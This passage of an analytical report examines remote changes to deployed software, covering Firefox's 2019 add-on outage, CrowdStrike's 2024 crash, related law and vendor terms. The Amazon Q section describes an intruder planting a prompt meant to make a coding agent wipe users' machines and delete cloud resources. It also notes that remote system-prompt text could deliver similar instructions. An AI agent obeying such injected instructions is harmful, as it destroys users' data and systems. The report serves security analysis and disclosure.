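| 5 May, 20:25 | Mozilla announces Firefox 66.0.4, a release that contains the repair |
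| 8 May | Firefox 66.0.5 follows with what Mozilla calls the permanent fix |
| 24 May | Mozilla deploys its last fix |

The times come from Rescorla's account, Mooney's report and the notices Mozilla posted for users. Mooney puts the expiry at midnight UTC, but Rescorla's time fits better with both accounts of how long the repair took.

Mozilla first tried to limit the damage by sending Firefox a new value for the time of its last add-on check, so that browsers that had not yet rechecked would wait before doing so. To estimate roughly how much this helped, suppose every browser stayed on, checked its add-ons daily and contacted Normandy every six hours, with both at random times. The average browser would have received the postponement nine hours after the expiry, when about 38% of browsers (9/24) would already have lost their add-ons. If Mozilla had sent only the new certificate, the average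 browser would have received it after nearly 12 hours, and about 49% would have lost their add-ons first. Real computers are off for much of the night, so the actual shares were probably different.

Re-signing all 15,000 add-ons would have taken too long, and users would have had to update some of them by hand. Mozilla instead issued a new intermediate certificate with the same name and public key as the old one. Firefox tries every matching certificate it knows about when it checks an add-on, so once the new certificate was installed, it could verify the existing add-ons unchanged.

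Issuing the certificate was slow because Mozilla keeps its root key offline, and an engineer had to drive to the secure location that housed it. After a few false starts, staff built an add-on that installed the certificate and made Firefox recheck all add-ons. Mozilla had signed this add-on with the new certificate, so it could run while the others could not.

Mozilla's two other ways to deliver code were a new release and Balrog, an update system that Firefox contacts every 12 hours. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) gives speed as the reason for choosing Studies. For a browser that is always on, checking every six hours instead of every 12 cuts the average wait from six hours to three. The advantage may have looked larger during the emergency because of some confusion at Mozilla about whether Balrog's interval was 12 or 24 hours.

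The repair did not fit the principles Mozilla had written after Looking Glass, because it did not test an idea. Rescorla acknowledged that Mozilla had designed Studies for experiments, not code fixes. The repair was easier to justify than Looking Glass, because people wanted their add-ons back and Mozilla told them publicly what it was sending.

Mozilla eventually issued eight versions of the repair add-on and six releases. Some were for older versions of Firefox, but others corrected defects in earlier fixes. Mozilla found that it had tested less thoroughly because the work was urgent and it had too few testers. Some users also lost data stored by their add-ons, including settings for one that Mozilla makes.

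### Sharing data to get the repair

The study could not reach anyone who had turned off Studies or telemetry. It also missed Firefox on Android, very old versions, and networks where a proxy inspects encrypted traffic. Mozilla's *Add-ons disabled or failing to install in Firefox* (2019), a page of running notices, told desktop users that they could turn Studies on, wait up to six hours for the repair and then turn Studies off again. Otherwise, they could wait for version 66.0.4, which came out about 35 hours after the study, though Firefox could take another day to offer it.

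This was an awkward choice for people who had refused data collection and used add-ons to protect their privacy. One commenter under the notice listed five disabled add-ons, including the script blocker NoScript and the ad blocker uBlock Origin, and refused to enable Studies because it meant accepting Mozilla's data policies. Another worried that many people would forget to restore their old settings.

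A commenter named David suggested changing a hidden setting so that Firefox would contact Normandy after a few seconds instead of six hours. Several people reported that this worked, and others reported that it didn't. Mozilla advised against workarounds in general because they might conflict with its fixes.

Mozilla then had data from people who had agreed to share it only to get their add-ons back. According to *What we do when things go wrong* (2019), Mozilla decided to delete all source telemetry and Studies data for every user covering the period from 11:00 UTC on 4 May to 11:00 UTC on 11 May. It also kept Studies switched off until at least 13 May so that people could check their settings first.

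*Delete telemetry data collected during hot fix rollout*, kparlante's internal record of the deletion, explains that requiring telemetry for the repair conflicted with treating telemetry as a sign of consent. Mozilla kept combined statistics without an identifier for each browser. It lost a week of data from people who had willingly shared it, and the interruption may have affected the results of other studies, but deleting the data for all users meant Mozilla did not have to guess which of them had consented.

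### How many people had switched Studies off

No published figure shows how many users missed the first repair because they had refused Studies or telemetry, or how many of them had refused because of Looking Glass. Mozilla (2018) wrote in August, nine months before the outage, that an "unknown portion" of its users sent no telemetry. It believed that the large majority did send it, but could not measure this.

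The following month, Mozilla tried to estimate how many Firefox users had turned telemetry off. Brinkmann (2018), in *Mozilla wants to estimate Firefox's Telemetry-off population*, describes an add-on that Mozilla sent to 1% of Firefox users to report whether telemetry was on. The add-on sent its report even if the user had turned telemetry off, and refusing it required changing a hidden setting that Mozilla's announcement did not mention. Some users were angry that Mozilla was contacting people who had opted out in order to count them. A reader asked for the result in a comment on Brinkmann's article in April 2019, but Mozilla does not appear to have published one.

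Even that result would not have shown people's reasons. Looking Glass went only to English-speaking users, so if refusals had jumped among them in December 2017 but not among other users, that would be fairly good evidence that the promotion was the cause. Mozilla does not seem to have published that comparison either.

The remaining evidence is anecdotal. One commenter who objected to enabling Studies in 2019 vaguely remembered that Mozilla had used it to push advertisements, perhaps for *Mr. Robot*, but didn't say whether this had affected their settings. Rescorla had also turned Studies off, and gave no reason beyond calling this a reasonable preference. People also refuse experiments because they dislike data collection or want a stable browser, and some employers turn telemetry off for their staff. The promotion very likely led some users to turn Studies off, since it gave them a new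 reason to, but the number could be small.

Mozilla could have avoided this problem, however many users it affected. Users who distrusted promotions or experiments could not refuse them and still receive urgent repairs through the same channel.

### Remote changes in Firefox today

Soon after the outage, Rescorla wrote that users should be able to accept updates, including urgent fixes, "but opt out of everything else". In July 2019 Mozilla said its engineers were already working on a fast channel that did not depend on telemetry or Studies. Mooney's report also proposed a "big red button" for sending a repair to everybody, a way to notify users of a known problem from within Firefox, and a search for anything else with an expiry date. The new intermediate certificate was due to expire in 2025.

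Mozilla separated remote fixes from telemetry in Firefox 148, according to its *Firefox Release Notes* (2026). That version came out on 24 February 2026, almost seven years after the outage. Users can now receive what Mozilla calls remote improvements without sharing telemetry or joining studies. Users who don't want remote improvements can clear a box labelled "Allow Firefox to improve features, performance, and stability between updates" and still get the regular monthly releases. Employers can block remote improvements for their staff with a policy setting described in Mozilla's *DisableRemoteImprovements*.

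Firefox has a separate checkbox for studies. Mozilla's current *About Studies* states that Firefox still enrols users automatically if they meet a study's criteria, and asks first only if the study needs data beyond what Mozilla normally collects. The `about:studies` page lists past and present studies, with a button to leave any that are running. Mozilla's *Data Collection* policy requires developers to provide a way to disable any connection from Firefox to Mozilla, if necessary through a hidden setting.

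Remote improvements are harder for users to follow. Mozilla's *Manage remote improvements settings in Firefox* says they range "from fixes to feature changes" but does not mention a list of the changes a browser has received. A user asked on Mozilla's support forum what the term covered and got no reply (*What exactly are "remote improvements"?*). The single checkbox also falls short of what Rescorla wanted, because users can't refuse feature changes between releases without also refusing fixes.

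Mozilla turned remote improvements on by default, except for people who had opted out of studies before version 148. The exception respects their earlier choice, although many may have meant to refuse experiments and not repairs. Someone who turned Studies off in 2017 because of Looking Glass, and has not changed the settings since, will still have to wait for a new release the next time Mozilla sends an urgent fix remotely.

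## CrowdStrike's faulty configuration file of July 2024

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike remotely sent its customers a faulty configuration file, which crashed about 8.5 million of the Windows computers the company protected. CrowdStrike later announced a stop control for AI agents, in 2026. In an earlier failure, in 2019, Firefox's add-ons stopped working because a certificate expired, and Mozilla used a remote change to repair most of them. A year after the CrowdStrike crash, an intruder got malicious instructions into an official release of Amazon's coding agent.

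### How the file reached customers who had delayed updates

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs a program called a *sensor* on each of a company's computers to watch for signs of attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating the sensor. One is to release a new version, which goes first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, then everyone else. Customers can keep any of their machines one or two versions behind the latest.

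CrowdStrike also sends out files it calls Rapid Response Content, which contain patterns that the installed sensor uses to record or block suspicious behaviour. It sends these files straight from its servers because attackers change their methods faster than it can issue new sensors. In July 2024 it did not yet release the files in stages, and customers who had chosen to stay on an older sensor received them without delay. Like a coding agent's feature flags, the files contain data and no program code.

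A bank that stayed two sensor versions behind could still receive the July file at the same time as everyone else. The fault affected Windows sensors from version 7.11 on. CrowdStrike had released that version nearly five months earlier, on 28 February, so most customers who delayed updates were probably running it or a later one.

### The missing value

Version 7.11 could detect attacks that abuse *named pipes*, which Windows programs use to exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in this new function. The function's definition listed 21 fields that a pattern could check, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20.

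CrowdStrike's tests missed the mistake because every pattern they used had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. The function passed 12 automated test cases and a stress test on 5 March. CrowdStrike then sent customers four patterns in March and April, and they all worked.

On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more patterns, one of which set a real condition on the 21st field. The company's Content Validator, which checks patterns before release, was also built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values, so it approved the file. CrowdStrike relied on this check, the March test and the success of the earlier patterns. It apparently did not test the new pattern in a working sensor before sending it out.

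The next time Windows notified a sensor of named-pipe activity, the sensor tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20. It read past the end of the list, treated what it found there as the address of some text and tried to read from that address. The address was invalid, so Windows crashed. If the sensor had first checked the length of the list, the other mistakes would not have caused a crash. CrowdStrike added that check on 25 July.

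Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) uses crash reports to confirm the invalid read and explains why it stopped the whole computer. An ordinary program with this fault would have closed, and the user could have restarted it. Part of CrowdStrike's sensor runs in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, where a failed component can't simply restart. Security companies accept this risk because a program in the kernel can see activity across the whole machine, start before some malware does and resist an intruder's attempts to disable it.

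### A 78-minute mistake and ten days of repairs

CrowdStrike sent the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Computers that were off or disconnected during that time were unaffected, but the others had already saved the file to disk. The sensor starts early when a computer boots, so many machines loaded the file, crashed, restarted and crashed again. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* describes more than 8 million systems in such reboot loops. These machines generally couldn't stay on long enough to receive a correction.

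To repair each computer, staff had to start it in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete the file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* notes that staff who could not automate this had to do it by hand on every machine. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of its Windows sensors online was back to more than 97% of its level before the update by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete after ten days.

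A coding agent's client is usually an ordinary program, so a bad flag that crashed it would leave Windows running. But the client could still get stuck in a similar loop, because it stores its remote configuration on disk. If a stored value crashed the client at startup before it could fetch a new one, correcting the value on the server would not help. The user would have to delete the stored copy or install a repaired release. Vendors could prevent this by making the client discard stored values after two failed starts, provided its built-in defaults were safe.

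### The cost and the lawsuits

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the outage affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was disproportionate because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* puts worldwide losses at billions of pounds but gives no more exact figure.

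Delta Air Lines estimates the outage cost it more than $500 million, according to AJC's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, affecting more than a million customers, while United cancelled about 1,500 flights. This gap suggests that the damage from a faulty file depends heavily on how quickly a customer can recover. CrowdStrike and Microsoft say Delta turned down their help.

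Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024, and CrowdStrike sued Delta. Both cases were still pending in June 2026. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* lists computer trespass among Delta's claims. That claim could matter to other vendors that change software remotely, because it raises the question of whether a customer who installs a program has agreed to every file the vendor later sends to it.

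Passengers and shareholders have had less success. The passengers blamed CrowdStrike's testing and deployment for their delays. They alleged that the outage had disrupted airlines' systems for calculating aircraft weight, checking in customers and answering calls, according to the order dismissing their suit, *Del Rio vs CrowdStrike*. Judge Robert Pitman issued that order in June 2025, ruling that a federal law on airline deregulation overrides such claims. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal in May 2026 without explaining its reasons (*Del Rio versus CrowdStrike*, 2026). *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit* (Curley, 2026) reports that a passenger asked the US Supreme Court in September to take the case.

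The shareholders accused CrowdStrike of misleading them about its software and testing. Pitman dismissed their suit on 12 January 2026, finding no plausible motive for fraud. The shareholders chose not to amend their complaint, which ended the case, according to Kessler Topaz, a law firm that represents investors.

Customers may also have trouble recovering their losses from insurers. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that one insurer told a federal court it owes United nothing because third parties have already fully compensated the airline.

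### What CrowdStrike changed

By 6 August 2024, CrowdStrike had changed how it builds and tests its detection content. Its build tools now check that the number of fields matches the number of values. Its automated tests set a real condition on every field, and staff test each new pattern instead of only the first of its type. CrowdStrike planned to release the corrected sensor code to customers by 9 August, including customers on versions as old as 7.11, and to add another check to the validator by 19 August. It also hired two outside companies to review the sensor's code.

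CrowdStrike also changed how it delivers detection files. It now releases new files to one group of machines at a time and collects data from each group before moving to the next. Customers can choose where and when their computers receive the files, and can subscribe to notes describing them. Those who delay sensor releases can now delay detection files too.

CrowdStrike said that August that the staged delivery and customer controls were already in place. It did not publish the size of each group or the length of each wait, so its report doesn't show how many machines a bad file would reach now. Microsoft has since pressed security companies to take similar precautions. CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors* (2025) reports that members of Microsoft's programme for antivirus vendors commit to testing how they respond to incidents, and are improving how they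 deploy updates. David Weston, the Microsoft executive in charge, has called gradual delivery a core principle in a blog post quoted by SecurityWeek. These commitments are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than a published test of how far a faulty file would spread in 2026.

The same kind of failure caused an outage at Cloudflare in November 2025. A small change made a configuration file larger than expected, and the file spread across the company's network and caused crashes. In both cases, the vendor sent data that its own installed software could not handle.

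### What an hour's wait costs

Suppose a vendor protects one million machines, all online, and prepares a change that crashes every machine it reaches. If the vendor sends the change to every machine at once, all one million crash. If the vendor sends it to 1% first, waits an hour, notices the failures and stops, 10,000 crash.

If the change is good and attackers are already at work, the wait leaves 990,000 machines unprotected for an extra hour. The table is based on the assumption that the change fully protects each machine as soon as it arrives.

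| | Sent to all at once | Sent to 1%, then an hour's wait |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that a bad change crashes | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Extra machines lost to a slow attack (0.1% of unprotected machines an hour) | 0 | 990 |
| Extra machines lost to a fast attack (10% an hour) | 0 | 99,000 |

Let *p* be the chance that a change is bad and *a* the share of unprotected machines that attackers take over in an hour. On average, staging prevents 990,000 × *p* crashes but allows attackers to take over 990,000 × *a* more machines. If a crash and a hack are equally harmful, staging is worthwhile whenever *p* is greater than *a*. That requires more than one change in 1,000 to be bad in the slow attack, and more than one in ten in the fast attack. If a hack is ten times as harmful as a crash, the threshold for the slow attack rises to one in 100.

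When no attack is under way, *a* is close to zero and waiting does almost no harm. CrowdStrike's July file seems to have been such a case. The company sent it "as part of regular operations" to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so an hour's delay would probably have harmed nobody. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to only 1% of the affected machines, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

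A one-hour wait might have been too short, though, because CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw the file and could have sent it to everyone by then. A safer rule is to hold the next stage until the first machines have reported that they are working, and to treat a missing report as a failure, since a crashed computer can't send one. This rule would still miss a fault that appears much later, such as Firefox's expiring certificate.

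Customer control lets an airline, for example, accept new detection files immediately on office laptops but a few hours later on the computers that check in passengers. If most customers waited, however, fewer machines would be left to reveal a fault, and the early adopters would be testing the file for everyone else.

### The tampering with Amazon Q

Staged rollout works well against accidents, because a faulty file isn't designed to hide its effects. It works less well against an intruder who has taken over the vendor's update channel, because the intruder can send code that does nothing until the rollout is complete.

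In July 2025 an intruder tampered with the Amazon Q Developer extension, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that runs in the VS Code editor. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that the intruder claimed to have proposed a change to the extension's public code on 13 July and received administrator access. AWS later found that the permissions of an access token in its build system were too broad. The intruder used the token to add malicious code, which AWS's release process automatically included in version 1.84.0 on 17 July.

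The added code contained a prompt. JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) explains that the code was meant to pass it to Amazon's command-line agent, which would produce commands to wipe the user's computer and delete cloud resources. The extension had been installed more than 964,000 times since its launch, though that figure does not show how many users received version 1.84.0.

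AWS says that a syntax error kept the code from running. The intruder claimed to have made it defective on purpose, to see whether Amazon would admit to weak security. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the first report of the incident, also judged the actual risk to be low. But Amazon's defences had not caused the error, and another intruder might have sent working code. Checking that the extension came from Amazon would not have helped users, because it did.

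### How Amazon withdrew the version

AWS replaced the stolen credentials, removed the malicious code and released version 1.85.0. It also withdrew 1.84.0 from the marketplace. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter critical of the company, complained that the version had vanished with no security advisory or note in the change log.

404 Media published its report on the morning of Wednesday 23 July, and AWS posted a bulletin at 6 p.m. Pacific time. The first version of AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) described a code change that somebody had "attempted" and said the issue had not affected any end users. It told customers to update, but readers could easily have thought that the malicious code had never left Amazon. Two days later AWS revised the bulletin to say that it had distributed the code with the extension. It asked customers to stop using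 every copy of version 1.84.0 and published a checksum to identify the file.

Kevin McLaughlin, in The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*, argued that an earlier advisory would have let customers check their computers immediately. AWS had not explained the delay on the record. It may have sensibly wanted to replace the credentials before drawing other attackers' attention to them, but that reason no longer applied once it had done so and released 1.85.0. People who already had 1.84.0 most needed the advisory, because removing that version from the marketplace left their copies in place.

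A version switch that blocked 1.84.0 could have protected them even if they never read the bulletin. The list of blocked versions would need separate credentials from the release, because an intruder who could change both could unblock 1.84.0. The switch would also need to run before the malicious code.

An intruder who took control of a remote configuration channel might not need a software release. CrowdStrike's detection files contain only patterns, which limits what an intruder could do with them, although the July crash shows that patterns can still cause enormous damage. An intruder could do more with system prompt text, because the model may act on it. For example, someone who controlled the remote text in Claude Code version 2.1.150 could have sent the agent instructions much like those in the Amazon Q release. The client's permission checks would still have applied, but they offer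 little protection in bypass mode.

Vendors can reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve each remote value, so that one stolen credential is not enough to change it. This might add a few minutes to an urgent repair, but the second person could also spot an honest mistake.

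## What users must be told, and what vendors tell them

AWS published its first bulletin about the tampered Amazon Q release six days after the release went out. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) has required makers of software and connected devices sold in the European Union to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning about a severe security incident. An incident counts as severe if it could put malicious code into a product, which fits the Amazon Q case. The company must also tell the affected users, and if it is too slow, the authorities may tell them instead.

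Most remote changes are not security incidents, so this duty doesn't cover them. Other rules apply to a vendor that removes a function, swaps a model or changes a default.

### European rules on changing a product in use

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) governs contracts between companies and consumers for digital products. Its Article 19 applies to contracts made since 1 January 2022. During the contract, a company may make changes beyond those needed to keep the product as agreed only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the company explains the change clearly.

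If the change harms the consumer's use of the product in more than a minor way, the company must also give notice reasonably in advance, in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The consumer then has at least 30 days to cancel and get back any money paid for the remaining period. This right doesn't apply if the company lets the consumer keep the unchanged version at no extra cost.

Article 19 covers any modification, however the vendor delivers it. If a vendor removed an agent's automatic mode from its cheap plan in order to save money, it would have to email its consumers the same notice whether it made the change through a new release or a feature flag.

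Emergency repairs are harder to classify. Article 19 exempts changes that are necessary to keep a product up to the agreed standard, which covers its security and its functions. Switching off automatic mode because of a flaw improves security but removes a function. A court might well accept a few days' interruption as part of the repair. If the vendor never restored the mode, it would have more trouble relying on this exemption, and consumers might be entitled to a lower price.

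The directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, so it does not cover a developer using an agent at work. It covers free products if the company uses the consumer's personal data for more than supplying the product or complying with the law. Free open-source software is exempt if the company uses that data only to improve the software's security or compatibility.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) bans companies from withholding the fact that a software update will make a digital product work worse. Member states have had to apply the ban since 27 September 2026. The preamble extends the ban to security updates, so a vendor can't skip the warning because the update also fixes a flaw. The definition of an update doesn't mention remote configuration, so a vendor might argue that a flag is not an update, though that argument would be weak if the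 flag had the same effect on the user as a release.

From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also require vendors to turn on automatic security updates by default where appropriate, offer a clear and easy way to opt out, and let users postpone them. *Recital 56*, a passage from the Act's preamble reproduced by Prighter, adds that users should be able to approve the installation as a final step.

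The same Act requires vendors to supply security updates separately from new features where this is technically feasible. Firefox users did not have that separation in 2019, and Claude Code's flags do not provide it now. Anthropic could probably add it easily, for example by letting users accept only flag values marked as security fixes. The Act may require this, depending on whether a changed flag counts as a security update.

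Another clause requires products to protect their configuration against changes "not authorised by the user". The clause is about data integrity and seems aimed at intruders, but read literally, it could also apply to a vendor's own unannounced flags. A vendor would reply that users authorised its changes when they accepted its terms.

The Act protects business customers as well as consumers. It covers a free product if the vendor makes money through it, for instance by selling other services on the same platform. It can also cover the vendor's servers if the product needs them to perform one of its functions, as a coding agent does.

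| Rule | Applies from | What users must get | Business customers | Free tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 2019/770, Article 19 | Contracts made since 1 January 2022 | An explanation of changes; for harmful ones, advance notice and a right to leave | No | If the company makes wider use of personal data |
| Directive 2024/825, point 23d | 27 September 2026 | A warning that an update will make the product work worse | No | Probably |
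| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14(8) | 11 September 2026 | News of a severe incident or an exploited flaw, and what to do about it | Yes | If commercial |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Annex I | 11 December 2027 | Security updates with an opt-out, and details of fixed flaws | Yes | If commercial |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, Section 5 | In force | No fixed notice, but no misleading statements or omissions | Small firms at least | Yes |

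### American law and remote disabling

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 19. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decisions, and leaving out a fact can be deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Customers can't sue under this Act, though many states have similar laws that let them.

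Nest, a maker of smart-home devices, bought a company called Revolv and then announced that it would turn off the servers behind Revolv's $300 home-automation hub, which would make the hubs stop working. FTC staff investigated whether this was unfair and closed the inquiry in July 2016 without taking action. Their closing letter cited the small number of hubs sold and Nest's offer of refunds. The case suggests that a company can disable a product people have bought if it compensates them, but a closing letter is not a ruling, and a larger shutdown without refunds might have ended differently.

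Section 5 probably protects users better against misleading controls than against silent changes. Grok Build's "Improve the model" setting did not stop the client from uploading whole projects. If a reasonable user would have expected the setting to prevent those uploads, its label might count as deceptive even though the setting did limit training. A case over a silent experiment with the system prompt would be harder to bring, because the FTC would have to show that the omission mattered to customers' choices.

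American lawyers argued about remote disabling a quarter of a century ago, and disputes over it go back further. In 1990 the software supplier Logisticon was in a payment dispute with the cosmetics company Revlon. Logisticon dialled into Revlon's computers and disabled the warehouse software, which stopped Revlon's distribution centres for about three days. Revlon called this extortion, and Logisticon compared it to repossessing goods that a customer hasn't paid for.

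Section 816 of the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a model law approved in 1999 by a national body of state law commissioners, let a supplier disable software remotely after cancelling a licence ("electronic self-help"), but only under conditions. The customer had to agree separately to a term allowing it, and the supplier had to give 15 days' notice that described the alleged breach and named someone to contact. The supplier could not disable the software if it had reason to know that doing so would endanger public health or safety. A revision in 2000 banned the practice for mass-market software.

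Suppliers argued that they needed a cheap remedy because a customer who stopped paying could keep using a program for years during a lawsuit. Business customers objected that the threat of a shutdown would force them to give in even when they were right, and that intruders could exploit the hidden controls. The commissioners banned electronic self-help outright in 2002 and stopped promoting the model law the next year. Only Virginia and Maryland had adopted it, while several other states had passed laws to protect their residents from it.

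The model law UCITA dealt with unpaid bills and broken licences. Its 15-day notice period was never meant for a vendor that finds a dangerous flaw and can't wait that long to act. But hosted services have since given suppliers much of the power that customers fought at the time.

### What vendors' terms allow

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) have two editions, both effective from 8 October 2025. The edition for the European Economic Area and Switzerland offers at least 30 days' notice, "where feasible", of changes that would materially reduce the service. Customers who leave because of a material change get a refund for the unused part of their subscription. The other edition, which covers most of the rest of the world, lets Anthropic change, suspend or end the service "at any time without notice". Anthropic says it will try to give reasonable notice if it stops offering a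 service, but accepts no liability for any change.

If Anthropic planned to remove a major feature, a hobbyist in Lyon could normally expect a month's warning and a partial refund, while one in Chicago would be promised neither. The product is the same, so the difference is most likely due to Article 19 and similar consumer rules.

Both editions make an exception for emergencies, when Anthropic may have to stop abuse, obey the law or deal with security or "operability" problems. The June withdrawal of Fable 5 easily fits the legal exception. "Operability" is much broader and might cover an ordinary shortage of computing capacity. Article 19 lists no exceptions for urgent changes, and contract terms that reduce consumers' rights are unenforceable under another article of the directive. Unless an urgent change counts as a repair, the hobbyist in Lyon might therefore be entitled to notice, even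 though Anthropic's terms seem to deny it.

Both editions also let Anthropic update its software, including automatically, without advance notice. The clause doesn't mention remote configuration, and Anthropic doesn't explain whether European users still get 30 days' notice when an automatic update removes a feature.

A freelance developer in Lyon who pays for Pro to do client work can't safely rely on the 30-day period in Anthropic's European consumer terms, or on Article 19. Anthropic's *Trust & Compliance Center* places individual use of Claude Code on the Free, Pro and Max plans under the consumer terms, but the European edition of those terms covers only people acting wholly or mainly outside their profession, and bars commercial use.

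Companies sign different terms. Anthropic promises to email people when it updates its commercial terms or usage policy. The promise doesn't cover updates to the consumer terms or changes to the product. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also make a company's access conditional on following the usage policy and cooperating with reasonable requests for information, including identity checks.

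A company can lose access to an AI service without being told why. In April 2026 a business found that Anthropic had cut off more than 60 of its accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). The business complained that it had received no explanation and could appeal only through a Google Form. Anthropic later restored the accounts, and the only apparent explanation was a false alarm, probably from an automated system. Anthropic could have named the rule it thought the company had broken and given a date for a decision without describing its detection methods, which it may have good reasons to keep from a suspected abuser.

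Google promises somewhat more to users everywhere. In its May 2024 general terms, it offers reasonable advance notice of material changes that harm people's use of a service, with almost exactly the same urgent exceptions as Anthropic's. GitHub, which makes the coding agent Copilot, has long reserved the right in its general terms to change or discontinue its service "with or without notice".

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) direct users in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK to a separate edition, and business customers to another. In its general edition of December 2024, OpenAI promised advance notice and a refund of prepaid fees if it discontinued a service. It makes no such promise to people who build GPTs, which are customised versions of its chatbot ChatGPT. In its *Service Terms*, OpenAI reserves the right to remove any GPT "at any time for any reason without notice".

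It is understandable that vendors write such broad terms. Almost any change to a model's training or instructions can shift its behaviour, so a company that promised notice of every shift would soon break its promise. But the terms are a poor guide to what a vendor will do. Anthropic, for example, often announces changes that its general terms would let it make without notice.

### What vendors disclose in practice

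Claude Code users get most of their information from release notes. Anthropic published notes on seven days between 30 October and 10 November 2026. The 9 November notes list 26 changes besides the new features. One lets mods act without a permission prompt, and another gives the agent guidance that Inter and Space Grotesk are good default typefaces.

A developer who skims such a list can easily miss an important change. According to the note for 31 October, settings fetched from Anthropic's servers now apply without an approval prompt on Team and Enterprise logins. Previously, a dialog asked developers before an employer's hook or proxy took effect. The next item is about a keyword that now appears in rainbow colours in the VS Code chat box. Anyone who missed the note will have trouble noticing the change, because its only visible sign is that the prompt no longer appears.

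The same release makes Claude Code reject any stored copy of the settings it can't verify. That protects against someone editing the file on a laptop, but not against an intruder who has taken over an owner's account. The dialog might have exposed such an intruder. Anthropic announced the change, but not prominently enough. A message at the next startup would have reached far more of the affected developers.

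Vendors are usually better at announcing that a model will be retired. Anthropic's policy is to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It also gave a month's notice in its release notes that fast mode for Opus 4.8 would end on 30 November 2026. After that date, requests for fast mode return an error instead of silently running at normal speed, which can break a script but lets its owner find out why.

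On the day Anthropic released Fable 5.2, it switched Pro and Max users who had saved Fable 5.1 as their choice to the new version. Team and Enterprise users moved only when their organisation allowed it. Anthropic published a command to switch back, but Pro and Max users had to read the release notes to learn that their saved choice had changed.

ChatGPT users have had less warning. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. In January 2026 it gave about two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o permanently.

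### OpenAI's rerouted chats

In September 2025 some ChatGPT users noticed that another model was answering messages they had sent to GPT-4o. OpenAI had announced on 2 September that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to a reasoning model. It considered this kind of model better at following its safety rules. It didn't announce when this began. In late September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on X that the company was testing the system, that the system switched models one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

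OpenAI had a serious reason for switching models, since parents had sued it the previous month over the suicide of their teenage son, who had confided in ChatGPT. A prominent warning might also hurt a distressed person, who could read it as an accusation. But OpenAI could have shown the name of the answering model in small type beside each reply. Without that label, people who had paid to use GPT-4o would only know to ask about a switch if they already suspected one.

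Claude Code gives users more say in a similar situation. Its "Switch models when a message is flagged" setting lets them choose to be asked each time a safeguard flags a message. Since 4 November 2026, the setting has also applied to subagents (helpers the main agent starts for part of a task), which stop if the user has chosen to be asked.

### Grok's published prompts

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations on X. The next day, xAI said that someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation, bypassing the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

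Publishing the prompts gave outsiders a dated record of each change that xAI chose to post. They couldn't verify that the bot was using the published text, because the prompt runs on xAI's servers. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, saying it had restored old instructions for 16 hours. An auditor would have needed to see that code as well as the prompt.

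Anthropic has published the system prompts of its Claude chat apps since August 2024, but in 2025 it stated in its documentation that it did not publish Claude Code's. People can extract the text that ships inside the client, as Thereallo and Milco did, and OpenAI includes Codex's prompts in the source code it publishes. Values sent from a server appear in neither the client's text nor the published code. Vendors could publish the text of each value with its start and end dates, waiting until an experiment ends if necessary.

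### Status pages

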